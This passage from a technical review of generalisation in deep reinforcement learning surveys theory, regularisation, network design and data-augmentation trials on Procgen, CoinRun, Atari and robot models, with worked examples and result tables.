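*Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar bound for agents that learn from fixed data. One part of the error shrinks only as the number of environments grows, however much data each one supplies. The paper also shows that the data can be misleading if nobody records which environment they came from. In its example with two environments, two actions appear always to give a reward of 1, because the data contain each action only from the environment where it gives that reward. A policy that relies on them gets an average reward of 0, while a third action that looks worthless gets 0.5.

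An agent with memory can do better if it works out which environment it is in. According to *RL for Latent MDPs* (2021), this is easier if every action in every state has noticeably different results in any two of the possible environments. Icy and dry roads do not meet this condition if the car handles differently only when it brakes. Without such a condition, learning can take on the order of A^(n−1) samples for n hidden environments and A actions, or about 38 billion for ten environments and 15 actions. *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs* (2024) restates the proof, which is by Kwon and colleagues.

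### No method works for every family of environments

All these positive results assume some connection between the training and test environments, as any guarantee of generalisation must. Kirk and colleagues compare this requirement to the No Free Lunch theorem, which says that no optimisation method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. They do not prove a version for generalisation, but a small case is easy to work out.

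Suppose that every corridor has two exits, and that in training a sign always points to the one with the prize. In one family of test corridors the signs are still right, and in another they are always wrong. The agent cannot tell the families apart before it leaves. If it follows the sign with probability q, it finds the prize with probability q in the first family and 1 − q in the second. These probabilities add up to 1 whatever the training method.

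Preferring the first family is an assumption, even if nobody would object to an agent that does well only there. Kirk and colleagues complain that researchers often leave such assumptions unstated. The most common is that training and test contexts come from the same distribution. Another is that a small set of underlying states generates many different images, as when the same room appears with different wallpaper. The agent can then learn to ignore the wallpaper. A third is that the state divides into parts, such as separate objects, each of which depends on only a few others. This could help an agent predict what happens in new combinations of familiar objects.

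### Do the assumptions hold in practice?

| Assumption | Procgen | Control tasks with changed physics |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution in training and test | Yes | Only in interpolation tests |
| The agent can see what differs | Mostly | Only if the experimenter reveals it |
| One policy is near-optimal everywhere | Plausible, if it reads the screen | Often not, without memory |
| Small differences for every state and action | No | No, in a deterministic simulator |

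The third row fits the CartPole experiment of Benjamins and colleagues, where one agent for all pole lengths did much worse than the specialists. This result suggests that no single policy without memory was near-optimal for all lengths. If so, even Weak Proximity fails.

The usual measure of similarity is a poor fit for the tasks in the last row. If a pole is a millimetre longer, a deterministic simulator moves it to a slightly different position. Malik and colleagues' measure treats two certain but different outcomes as completely different, however close they are, so the Simulation Lemma guarantees nothing for these tasks. Yet agents trained on varied physics often succeed on new values from the same range. This does not contradict the worst-case theorems, which prove only that some families are hard. For the same reason, the theorems cannot explain why PPO fails on a particular game.

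The epistemic POMDP makes predictions that are easier to check. An overfitted agent should often fail by repeating itself, as Zhang and colleagues' maze agent did when it spent most of an episode stuck in a corner. Random actions should help an agent that is unsure and can try again, but hurt where mistakes have serious consequences. LEEP's gains in Maze and Heist fit this prediction, since a wrong turn in those games mainly wastes time. Keshari's results fit it too, though their cause is not certain: sampling from a policy's probabilities beats taking its most probable action in some Procgen games but not in others. Zisselman and colleagues warn that agents should limit exploration at test time where a wrong action could be disastrous.

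LEEP can detect uncertainty only if its policies disagree. If the coin is at the far right in every CoinRun training level, all four policies would probably learn to run right, even though each trains on a different set of levels. If the coin were then moved at test time, LEEP would detect no uncertainty and would still run right, as PPO does.

The theory also implies that the best test policy generally needs memory, but an agent with memory may not learn that policy. Zisselman and colleagues trained an agent with memory on 128 mazes whose walls and goal were invisible. The agent could have learned to search any maze, but although it solved 85% of the training mazes, it did only about as well as a random policy in new ones. This is consistent with the agent using its memory to recognise which training maze it was in. In Procgen, their ordinary reward-trained agents generalised worse with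 memory than without it.

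## Trials of regularisation and network design

In 2018, researchers began to test the regularisation techniques of supervised learning on reinforcement learning agents. Other trials changed the size or layout of the network without changing the training objective.

### Penalties and noise

An *L2 penalty*, or weight decay, discourages large weights by adding the sum of their squares, times a small constant, to the training loss. *Dropout* sets randomly chosen units to zero during training, so that the network cannot rely on just a few of them. *Batch normalisation* rescales the values inside the network using the mean and variance of the current batch. These differ slightly between batches, which also adds noise.

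Many Atari games have alternative modes for human players, so they can serve as a zero-shot test. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) trained deep Q-networks on the default modes of four games for 50 million frames and tested them on nine variants. They trained some agents with both L2 regularisation (weight 0.0001) and dropout (rate 0.05 in the convolutional layers and 0.1 in the layer after them). The table gives average scores over five runs for five of the variants. The agents in the last column trained on the variant itself, without regularisation.

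| Variant | No regularisation | Dropout and L2 | Trained on the variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, with buses and faster traffic | 0.2 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Freeway, with cars that change speed | 15.8 | 20.6 | 29.9 |
| Hero, starting at level 5 | 82 | 117 | 1,425 |
| Breakout, with hidden bricks | 43 | 31 | 68 |
| Space Invaders, with moving shields | 259 | 456 | 754 |

Regularisation raised the score in seven of the nine variants, but in most of them the agents still did far worse than agents trained on the variant itself. In Freeway the score rose from 0.2 to 5.8, only slightly above the 5.0 scored by repeating the single best action throughout the game. Farebrother and colleagues had also chosen their regularisation settings on Freeway. They found a larger benefit when agents could train further on the new variant, though this is no longer a zero-shot test. After another 50 million frames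 on the Hero variant, regularised agents averaged 4,105 points and unregularised ones 497.

In CoinRun, the training and test levels differ only in their seeds. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on 500 levels and found that an L2 penalty worked best with a weight of 0.0001 and dropout with a rate of 0.1. Both narrowed the generalisation gap. The dropout agents learned more slowly, so they trained for twice as many steps, but dropout still narrowed the gap less than the L2 penalty did. Adding batch normalisation after every convolutional layer and covering parts of the image with coloured rectangles each raised the test score too.

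Randomness in the agent's behaviour helped more than any of these. In one version, the experimenters replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones. In another, they increased PPO's *entropy bonus*, a term in the objective that rewards the agent for spreading probability over several actions. Both versions brought similar improvements. Randomness may help by taking the agent to parts of its training levels that it would otherwise miss. It may also help in new levels, as Ghosh and colleagues' theory suggests, because an agent that stays somewhat random can free itself when it gets stuck. The CoinRun trials did not test which explanation is right. Cobbe and colleagues expect a smaller benefit in games that are already highly random.

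Agents with all three of an L2 penalty, batch normalisation and coloured rectangles did only slightly better than agents with one of them, perhaps because all three counteract the same causes of overfitting. Cobbe and colleagues also had little success combining random actions or a high entropy bonus with the other methods, and could not explain why.

### Why dropout disturbs PPO

In *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*, Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019) explain how noise such as dropout can harm reinforcement learning. Unlike an image classifier, an agent collects its training data using the network to which the noise is applied. If dropout removes the wrong units just as a CoinRun agent reaches a pit, the agent may fall in and never see the rest of the level. Noise also makes the value function's estimates less reliable, and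 PPO needs those estimates to calculate advantages.

Dropout also interferes with PPO's clipped objective, which depends on the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. In an invented example, the network gives "jump" a probability of 0.5 when the agent acts and 0.65 during the update, only because dropout has removed different units. The ratio is 1.3, above the usual limit of 1.2, even though the agent has learned nothing. If jumping was a good action, clipping then prevents PPO from learning from it.

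Igl and colleagues' remedy is *selective noise injection*. The agent switches the noise off when it collects experience and when it estimates values. It then updates the policy with a mixture of two gradients:

gradient = λ × (gradient with noise off) + (1 − λ) × (gradient with noise on)

The first part is steadier, and the second keeps the regularising effect of the noise. With dropout, switching the noise "off" means removing the same units while a batch of experience is collected and during every update that uses it.

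They combined this with an *information bottleneck*, which limits how much the policy can learn about each screen. The network summarises the screen in a list of numbers, adds random noise to each, and pays a penalty for precision. For a number with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the penalty is:

β × ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. A number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on every screen adds no penalty but carries no information. One with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1 on a given screen adds a penalty of about 3.8β for that screen, which is worthwhile only if the number helps the agent earn enough extra reward. Details such as background colour should therefore tend to disappear from the summary, though they may survive if they help the agent recognise its training levels.

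Igl and colleagues first tested the combination in a grid world with one to three connected rooms and a new layout in every episode. The agent trained with it reached the goal in 43% of two-room layouts and 21% of three-room layouts, while their other fully trained agents reached it in under 3% of two-room layouts and no three-room layouts. This experiment had no separate test levels, so it measures whether an agent can learn at all when it rarely sees the same state twice.

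Igl and colleagues trained agents on 500 CoinRun levels, all with an L2 penalty and data augmentation. Adding an information bottleneck with selective noise injection raised the test score further. Adding dropout or batch normalisation lowered it, and selective noise injection reduced the harm from dropout but did not eliminate it. These results are consistent with those of Cobbe and colleagues, who compared their combination of three methods with each method alone, not with the L2 penalty and augmentation together. Without the L2 penalty and augmentation, agents with a bottleneck learned faster but still eventually overfitted.

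An information bottleneck may also help when the physics changes. *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes one that tightens gradually during training. On CartPole, the resulting policy handled physical parameters more than ten times as large as those in training and did far better than the baseline.

### Observational overfitting

Some networks generalise better than others without any penalty or added noise. *Implicit regularisation* means that the network's design and the training algorithm favour some solutions over others, although the loss does not. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) studied it in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, using environments where only the agent's view of the world changes between levels.

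Song and colleagues began with the *Sonic* benchmark. They mapped which parts of the screen most influenced a trained agent and found that these included the timer, the scoreboard, clouds and other background objects. All of these change as Sonic advances through a level, so an agent can use them to tell how far it has got. An agent that saw only the scoreboard reached the same training reward, about 5,000, as an agent that saw the whole screen. When they covered the scoreboard during training, the average test reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another.

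They describe such cases with a simple formula:

observation = h( f(s), g_θ(s) )

Here s is the true state and θ identifies the level. The function f gives features that mean the same in every level, such as the positions of monsters, while g_θ gives features whose relation to the state differs between levels, such as the background. The function h combines both sets of features into what the agent sees. An agent that relies on g_θ can perform perfectly in training and fail in a new level. This failure is called *observational overfitting*.

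In an invented example, the state is one number s, the distance of a cart from its target, and the best action is −0.5s. The agent sees two numbers. The first is always s, and the second is s in level A but −s in level B. The policy multiplies them by weights k₁ and k₂ and adds the results.

| Weights (k₁, k₂) | Action in level A | Action in level B |
|---|---|---|
| (−0.5, 0) | −0.5s | −0.5s |
| (−0.25, −0.25) | −0.5s | 0 |
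| (0, −0.5) | −0.5s | +0.5s |

All three policies are perfect in level A, but only the first also works in level B. Starting with both weights at zero and training only in level A, gradient descent finds the second policy, because the two inputs are always equal there, so both weights receive the same updates. Training in both levels would leave the first policy as the only solution.

Song and colleagues' own version is a *linear quadratic regulator*, a standard control problem in which the next state is a linear function of the state and action, and the penalty grows with their squares. The agent receives 100 useful inputs and 1,000 that depend on the level. The generalisation gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of level-dependent inputs. For a one-step version, they prove that gradient descent cannot remove the policy's dependence on those inputs, so some gap always remains.

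They then replaced the policy's single weight matrix with a product of several matrices. That product is still a matrix, so the new policy can represent only what the old one could. Yet adding layers or making them wider narrowed the gap, even though the loss contained no penalty in either case. The extra parameters only changed the route of gradient descent, which ended at a policy with smaller overall weights.

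The effect was less consistent with PPO on simulated control tasks. Agents trained on ten levels often did better on new levels if their networks were deeper or wider, though this depended on the task and the type of unit. Extra layers of one type helped on CartPole but made it harder to train the HalfCheetah robot.

Song and colleagues compared three networks from the CoinRun trials and found that those with more parameters memorised fewer levels. Nature has three convolutional layers and the fewest parameters. IMPALA has 15 layers and *residual connections*, shortcuts that add a block's input to its output. IMPALA-Large is a deeper version of IMPALA and has the most parameters. The agents saw only the level-dependent features, so they could score well only by memorising every level. On the linear control task, Nature memorised 30 levels but not 50, IMPALA memorised two but not five, and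 IMPALA-Large could not memorise even two. On new CoinRun levels, IMPALA-Large performed best and Nature worst.

### Predicting generalisation from the network

If extra parameters can narrow the generalisation gap, their number is a poor predictor of generalisation. Song and colleagues tried more refined measures from supervised learning theory, most of which combine the sizes of the weights in each layer. In the linear control task, bounds based on spectral norms (the most that each layer can stretch its input) grew rapidly with depth, while the actual gap shrank. Measures based on the Frobenius norm and the Fisher–Rao norm also failed to predict the effect of depth, although they predict it in supervised learning. Only the product of the layers' nuclear norms predicted the effect of width.

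On CoinRun, Song and colleagues measured each network's *margin*, which is the gap between its scores for the chosen action and the runner-up, divided by a measure of the size of its weights. Larger networks had smaller margins, mostly because the divisor grew quickly. They still generalised better, although smaller margins are a sign of worse generalisation in supervised learning.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, measure the complexity of a network's behaviour instead of its weights. They take two training inputs, such as two game screens, blend them in different proportions, and record how the network's output changes along the way. They then fit a polynomial to the output and calculate its *effective degree*:

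effective degree = |c₁| + 2|c₂| + 3|c₃|

The numbers c₁ to c₃ are the coefficients of the terms of degree one to three. An output that changes steadily might have coefficients 0.3, 0 and 0, which give an effective degree of 0.3. One that wavers might have 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, which give 0.9.

Adding this quantity to PPO's loss penalises policies that waver. Zhang and colleagues tried it on four Procgen games, with 500 hard training levels, three runs per game and 50 million steps (100 million for Fruitbot). The penalty raised the final test score in Dodgeball, Fruitbot and StarPilot, and made agents learn faster in Jumper. Zhang and colleagues warn that the penalty may fail when the wrong features are simpler than the right ones. CoinRun with the coin always at the far right is a likely example, because running right is simpler than finding a coin.

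A more direct approach is to learn the relationship between weights and generalisation from examples. Moulin, Francois-Lavet and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging weights signals*, trained many PPO agents and measured each one's average reward in unseen environments. They then trained a separate network to predict that reward from the agent's weights. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual rewards for two kinds of predictor.

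| What the predictor receives | Minigrid maze | CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| The weights themselves | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Statistics of each layer, such as its variance | 0.89 | 0.57 |

Moulin and colleagues added the second predictor's estimate to PPO's objective, so that training favoured weights with a high predicted score. They trained 30 agents with each version of PPO and tested them on 1,000 unseen environments. The modified version had a higher average reward throughout training in both games.

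However, the predictor may partly have learned to recognise which agents had learned more of the game. It was trained to predict reward in new environments rather than the generalisation gap, and an agent that has learned almost nothing scores badly in any environment. The CoinRun agents it learned from had trained on 20 levels for only 150,000 steps, compared with 256 million in Cobbe and colleagues' main experiment. Even for these agents, a correlation of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variation between them.

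### Network size and layout

IMPALA needed far fewer training levels than Nature to close the generalisation gap on CoinRun. It is deeper, but Song and colleagues count only about 4% more parameters (622,000 against 600,000), so most of its advantage must come from its design. Cobbe and colleagues' IMPALA-Large, with five residual blocks instead of three and twice as many channels per layer, did better still, but they saw diminishing returns beyond that size.

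In the later Procgen study, Cobbe and colleagues kept IMPALA's design and multiplied its channels by 1, 2 or 4, which multiplies the parameters by roughly 1, 4 or 16. Larger networks had higher test scores after training on a limited set of levels, and learned faster when the supply of levels was unlimited.

Jesson and Jiang (2024), in *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, changed the input as well. They started from VSOP, a policy-gradient algorithm that uses dropout to guide exploration, and gave the agent the last eight frames instead of one. Its network used three-dimensional convolutions, which detect patterns across time as well as across the image. A second version, with 16 frames and twice as many channels, raised the average normalised test score on Procgen from 0.42 with ordinary VSOP to 0.64. The *optimality gap*, the average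 shortfall from a score of 1, fell from 0.58 to 0.36. This differs from a generalisation gap, because an agent that plays equally badly on every level also has a large optimality gap.

The second version changed the frames, the width and several training settings at once, so it is unclear which of them mattered. Jesson and Jiang also gave PPO eight frames and three-dimensional convolutions, but it did not improve similarly and performed worse in some games. They suspect that PPO does not collect new information fast enough to benefit from a more powerful network. However, they did not try a wider network with PPO, and wider networks helped PPO in the Procgen study.

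Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) arrived at another design, described in *Impoola*, after a programming mistake removed almost all of one large layer from an IMPALA network and the agent still played well. The network's convolutional layers produce small maps, each recording where on the screen the network has detected some feature. With twice the usual number of channels, IMPALA has 64 maps of 8 × 8 values. It places all 4,096 values in one list and connects each to 256 units, which takes about a million weights, or 73% of the whole network.

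Impoola replaces each feature map with its average, which leaves only 64 values and reduces the network from 1.44 million parameters to 0.41 million. Trumpp and colleagues compared several widths of both networks on all 16 Procgen games, with five runs per game. Their largest Impoola network scored 17% higher than IMPALA in testing and had 35% fewer parameters. Impoola also beat networks that pruned weights and networks that restarted inactive units to counter loss of plasticity, a decline in the ability to keep learning.

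Averaging probably helps because it discards much of the information about where things are on the screen. When Trumpp and colleagues shifted the characters in an image of BigFish, IMPALA's action probabilities changed considerably, while Impoola's stayed fairly stable. In some games, such as CoinRun and Ninja, the camera follows the agent, so an object's position on the screen also indicates its distance from the agent. IMPALA had an advantage in these games on easy levels, especially early in training, but not on hard levels.

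Designers can also give the agent the relevant features directly. In *Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues convert each Atari screen into maps that mark where each kind of object is. Agents with these maps coped much better with unseen visual changes and still had competitive scores in the normal games. Agents that received both the maps and the original image were also more robust than agents with the image alone, and needed less experience. In Song and colleagues' terms, the designer supplies f and leaves out g_θ. The designer must know in advance which objects matter and have a detector that still works when their appearance changes.

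### Better training or better transfer

A technique can raise an agent's test score by helping it transfer more of what it has learned or by helping it learn more. The Procgen trials of wider networks do not separate these effects, because the same networks also learned faster on unlimited levels. Jesson and Jiang's test scores and the test curves for the simplicity penalty do not separate them either. Impoola's results on easy levels suggest better transfer, because its training score was only slightly higher than IMPALA's but its test score was clearly higher. On hard levels, both scores were higher than IMPALA's.

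Song and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that some networks transfer better than others. They trained 16 networks, most of them designed for image classification, on 100 CoinRun levels. Thirteen reached the maximum training reward of 10, yet their test rewards ranged from 3.0 to 6.5. Size does not explain the range, since residual networks with 50, 101 and 152 layers had test rewards of 5.5, 5.0 and 5.5.

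Comparing agents with equal training scores still doesn't isolate the effect of the network, because each agent collects its own data. Image classifiers, by contrast, can all train on the same pictures. An agent that learns quickly reaches the later parts of its levels sooner, so it trains on more varied screens, and this variety may help it in new levels. Song and colleagues' linear control task avoids the problem because gradient descent can use the exact cost instead of the experience an agent would have to collect by playing a video game.

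## Trials of data augmentation

Impoola's design makes an agent less sensitive to where things are on the screen. Data augmentation can have a similar effect, but it changes the training images instead of the network. These changes should not affect which action is right. For example, a CoinRun character at the edge of a pit should jump whether the sky is blue or green.

Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, define a suitable alteration f as one that leaves both the policy and the value function unchanged. For every screen s and action a:

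π(a | s) = π(a | f(s)) and V(s) = V(f(s))

These are the most common alterations:

| Augmentation | Change to the image | What it treats as irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Crop | Cuts out a random part, often after padding the edges | Exact position on the screen |
| Cutout | Covers random rectangles with black or another colour | Any one small region |
| Greyscale, colour jitter | Removes or shifts the colours | Colour |
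| Random convolution | Passes the image through a network layer with random weights | Colour and texture |
| Flip | Mirrors the image | Left and right |
| Rotation | Turns the image by a multiple of 90° | Which way is up |

### The first trials

In the CoinRun trials of Cobbe and colleagues, a form of cutout that used coloured rectangles helped agents. The researchers expected other augmentations to work about as well, and expected the value of each to vary between environments. Later trials support the second prediction much better than the first.

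Lee et al. (2019), in *Network Randomization*, put a random convolutional layer between the screen and the agent. They redrew the layer's weights at every training iteration, so the same level appeared in different colours and textures, but they left the image unaltered about one time in ten. An extra loss, feature matching, pulled the network's internal features for an altered screen towards its features for the original. At test time, the agent averaged its action probabilities over ten random versions of each screen.

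They first trained agents on a single CoinRun level for 100 million steps, then changed only the background. These are the success rates in per cent, averaged over three runs:

| Method | Familiar background | New backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 34.6 |
| PPO with dropout | 100 | 25.3 |
| PPO with an L2 penalty | 98.3 | 34.1 |
| PPO with cutout | 100 | 41.9 |
| PPO with colour jitter | 100 | 43.1 |
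| PPO with random convolutions and feature matching | 100 | 78.1 |

In a larger test, agents trained on 500 levels that used half of the game's visual themes, then played 1,000 new levels that used the other half. The success rate was 58.7% with random convolutions and 39.8% with cutout. In a three-dimensional maze, an agent trained with random convolutions on one style of walls and floors scored 358 in new styles. An ordinary PPO agent scored 55 after training on one style and 218 after training on 16.

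Laskin, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data*, compared many augmentations under one name, RAD. RAD leaves the learning algorithm alone and alters the stored screens just before each update. Agents often receive several frames at once so that they can judge speed, and RAD alters all of these in the same way to keep the movement visible. The table gives test returns on three Procgen games after 20 million steps of PPO on 200 levels, averaged over three runs:

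| Game | No augmentation | Crop | Cutout (black) | Flip | Colour jitter | Random convolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 4.3 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| StarPilot | 20.3 | 24.3 | 24.5 | 20.7 | 20.6 | 11.0 |
| Jumper | 6.0 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.9 | 5.2 |

In BigFish, an agent trained with crops on 100 levels scored 5.4, more than an agent trained without crops on 200 levels. In Jumper, every augmentation slightly lowered the average score. Laskin and colleagues attribute this to the fact that Jumper requires agents to generalise to new map layouts.

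Cropping both moves the image and hides its edges. Laskin and colleagues tested the two effects separately on a simulated walking task and found that the benefit came from moving the image, while hiding the edges made little difference. They measured learning in the training environment, not transfer to new ones.

Random convolution was the best method in Lee and colleagues' trials but among the worst in BigFish and StarPilot. Lee and colleagues tested agents on themes they had never seen, whereas standard Procgen tests use levels from the same generator as the training levels, so the agent has probably seen most of the themes. Laskin and colleagues also tested agents on unseen themes, in CoinRun, and found that random convolution, colour jitter and coloured cutout all helped more than cropping.

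### What goes wrong with PPO

Part of the damage may come from the way RAD fits into PPO. At each screen s, PPO tries to raise the average advantage of the new policy's actions. The old policy chose the actions in the data, so PPO corrects for the difference by weighting each action with a ratio of probabilities. Leaving out the clipping, the calculation is:

sum over a of π_new(a | s) A(s, a) = average over a drawn from π_old(· | s) of [π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)] A(s, a)

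The two sides are equal because the average multiplies each term by π_old(a | s), which cancels the denominator. Raileanu and colleagues point out that RAD puts the altered screen into the numerator only:

π_new(a | f(s)) / π_old(a | s)

After the cancellation, the sum of π_new(a | f(s)) A(s, a) remains. It measures the agent's behaviour on the altered screen rather than on the screen where it acted. The behaviour on the two screens matches only if the policy already treats them alike, which PPO's objective does not make it do.

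Suppose an agent jumps or waits with equal probability on the original screen, and the advantages are +1 for jumping and −1 for waiting (these numbers are invented). Before any update, the probability-weighted sum of the advantages should be 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and both ratios should be 1. If the agent jumps with probability 0.9 on a recoloured version, the sum is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, although the policy has not changed. The ratios are 1.8 for jumping and 0.2 for waiting. Both are outside PPO's limits of 1.2 and 0.8, so clipping prevents the agent from learning anything from this screen, and it still jumps or waits with equal probability on the original. Dropout disturbs the ratio in much the same way.

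Computing both probabilities from the altered screen makes the ratio start at 1, but it does not solve the problem, because the denominator is no longer the probability with which the agent chose the action. Lee and colleagues' method avoids this mismatch by also applying the random layer while the agent plays, but the agent must then act on distorted images.

### Making the policy and value function agree

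Raileanu and colleagues leave PPO's objective as it is and use the altered screens only in two added penalties:

objective = J_PPO − α (G_π + G_V)

G_π = sum over a of π(a | s) ln[ π(a | s) / π(a | f(s)) ]

G_V = ( V(s) − V(f(s)) )²

G_π measures how much the agent's action probabilities differ between the original and altered screens, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the probabilities are identical, and 0.51 in the jumping example. G_V is the squared difference between the value function's estimates for the two screens. If the estimated return is 6 on the original screen and 4 on the altered one, the penalty is 4. Raileanu and colleagues set α to 0.1 and adjust only the outputs for the altered screen, so the original screen's outputs act as fixed targets. They call the method DrAC, for data-regularised actor-critic.

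The experimenter still has to choose an augmentation. Raileanu and colleagues treat this as a *bandit* problem, in which a program repeatedly chooses among options with unknown pay-offs. Before update number t, it picks the augmentation f with the highest value of:

average recent return after using f + c √( ln t / N(f) )

N(f) is the number of times the program has used f, and c is 0.1. The second term favours augmentations that the program has rarely tried. For example, if t = 100 and cropping averages 5.00 after 50 uses while rotation averages 4.95 after four, their totals are 5.03 and 5.06, so the program tries rotation again. The program averages only the last ten results for each augmentation because returns rise as the agent improves. It settled on cropping early in Dodgeball, but took 15 million of the 25 million training steps to settle on colour jitter in Ninja.

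### A gain of 40 per cent over PPO

Raileanu and colleagues tested their method on all 16 Procgen games with 200 easy training levels and ten runs per game. They divided each score by plain PPO's score in the same game, then averaged over the games:

| Method | Training return, % of PPO | Test return, % of PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Random convolutions with feature matching | 87.6 | 78.0 |
| RAD, best augmentation for each game | 109.1 | 131.3 |
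| DrAC, best augmentation for each game | 119.6 | 138.1 |
| DrAC, augmentation chosen by the bandit | 118.9 | 139.7 |
| DrAC, cropping in every game | 112.8 | 132.7 |
| DrAC, augmentation chosen at random | 99.5 | 103.4 |
| Policy penalty only, best augmentation | 117.7 | 126.6 |
| Value penalty only, best augmentation | 108.2 | 115.4 |

The widely quoted gain of 40% is the bandit version's average test return relative to plain PPO. The training return also rose by 19%, so part of the gain came from better learning rather than better transfer. A few games with low PPO scores pull up the average, such as BigFish, where the return rose from 4.0 to 9.7, and Plunder, where it rose from 5.0 to 8.9. The median gain was 18.5%. (The published scores for individual games list PPO's test return in Dodgeball as 11.7. This must be a misprint, since it would reduce the average gain to about 23%.)

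Most of the gain comes from cropping. The bandit scores seven points higher than using cropping for every game, and the standard deviations are eight to eleven points. Still, the bandit has one advantage over the "best augmentation" rows, because it chooses augmentations by their returns during training, while Raileanu and colleagues picked the best augmentation for each game by its test score.

Correcting the ratio also matters less when the augmentation suits the game. RAD with the best augmentations was only seven points behind DrAC, but the gap was much larger with poor ones. With greyscale or random convolution in Chaser, Miner and StarPilot, RAD fell well below plain PPO, while DrAC matched or beat PPO.

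Cropping was best in about half of the games, colour jitter was best in Climber, Miner and Ninja, and random convolution was best in CoinRun and Jumper. In Laskin and colleagues' smaller trial, random convolution had seemed to do harm in some games, including Jumper. Raileanu and colleagues note that intuition is a poor guide to which augmentation will work best, because Ninja looks similar to Jumper but did best with a different one.

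One trial also tested whether agents had learned to ignore the background. It gave familiar screens backgrounds from other games and measured how much the action probabilities changed, where 0 means no change. The average was 0.25 for PPO, 0.19 for RAD and 0.16 for DrAC with the bandit. Augmentation therefore reduced the agents' dependence on the background by about a quarter with RAD and a third with DrAC, but did not remove it.

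### Blending two screens

*Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Regularization* (2020) proposes *mixreg*, which combines two screens from the agent's experience:

new screen = λ × (screen i) + (1 − λ) × (screen j)

The method blends the training targets in the same proportions as the screens. If the target values for the two screens are 2 and 8 and λ is 0.75, the blended target is 3.5. Blending the screens alone may not help, because neither original target suits the new image. Blending both encourages the network's outputs to change steadily from one screen to another. The paper's plots for six Procgen games show smoother value functions with this blending.

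Mixreg trains on blends of two screens, which, unlike crops, could not occur in the game and have no obvious right action. It therefore assumes that a smooth policy will do better on new levels, but makes no assumption about which details are irrelevant. In Raileanu and colleagues' comparison, its average test return was 114.6% of PPO's. Cropping achieved a higher return, but mixreg does not require the experimenter to choose an augmentation for each game.

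### Stabilising augmented Q-learning

In Q-learning, which has no probability ratio, augmentation can instead disturb the target. The agent calculates this target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), from the next screen, so the target varies with the augmentation if the agent alters that screen too. If r = 0, γ = 0.9 and the highest Q-value varies between 6 and 12 under different colours, the target for the same move varies between 5.4 and 10.8. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists this kind of variance among the main drawbacks of strong augmentations.

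Several methods address the problem for simulated robots that learn from camera images. DrQ (2020) shifts the image by a few pixels and averages the Q-values and targets over several shifts. SODA, which Hansen and Wang introduced in 2021, trains the policy only on the original images, as *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) explains. A separate task trains the network to produce similar features for original and altered images. SODA also introduced the *overlay*, which blends the agent's view with an unrelated photograph.

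SVEA, from Hansen, Su and Wang (2021), alters the current image but calculates the target y from the original next image:

loss = ½ (Q(s, a) − y)² + ½ (Q(f(s), a) − y)²

SVEA gives altered images the same steady target as the originals, but gives only original images to the policy. Its successor, SADA (2024), also gives altered images to the policy, which worked better for small convolutional networks in the SADA paper's experiments.

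Researchers disagree about whether augmentation makes learning faster or slower. *DeGuV* (2025) says that augmentation inevitably reduces efficiency, because the agent has to learn from a wider range of images. Yet Laskin and colleagues found that crops and small shifts made SAC, the off-policy algorithm used in several of the physics trials, learn far faster from images. The difference may depend on how strongly the images are altered, since shifting an image by a few pixels changes it much less than overlaying a photograph.

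### A trial on large robot models

Almost all of these trials used small networks that learned from scratch. In *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training*, Grooten and Vanschoren (2026) instead tested augmentation on π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, two *vision-language-action models*, which are large pretrained networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They trained the models further with PPO on ten simulated tabletop tasks, then tested them on 1,662 variants with new textures, lighting, object layouts, camera angles or image noise. During training, the models chose their actions from unaugmented images, and only the PPO updates used augmented ones.

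| Augmentation during updates | π0.5, success on changed tasks (%) | GR00T N1.5, success on changed tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9 | 66.0 |
| Overlay, policy and value function | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Overlay, policy only | 4.3 | 0.0 |
| Overlay, value function only | 81.7 | 66.0 |
| Random shift, value function only | 78.9 | 76.0 |
| Overlay and shift, value function only | 75.9 | 69.0 |

Grooten and Vanschoren conclude that developers should augment only the value function, the opposite of SADA's recommendation. But their policy updates have the fault that Raileanu and colleagues had identified: the models chose their actions from clean images, and PPO then calculated the new probabilities of those actions from altered ones. Grooten and Vanschoren suspect that PPO clipped too many updates as a result. They did not try a separate penalty like G_π, which helped more in Procgen than the penalty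 on the value function. Their results are strong evidence against using altered images in PPO's probability ratio, but not against teaching the policy to ignore irrelevant details in some other way.

The gains are less certain than the collapses because each setting had only one training run. For π0.5, the largest gains were on camera angles and image noise. On both, the model without augmentation was ahead for much of training, by as much as 12 points at epoch 200 of 300, so stopping earlier would have reversed the result.

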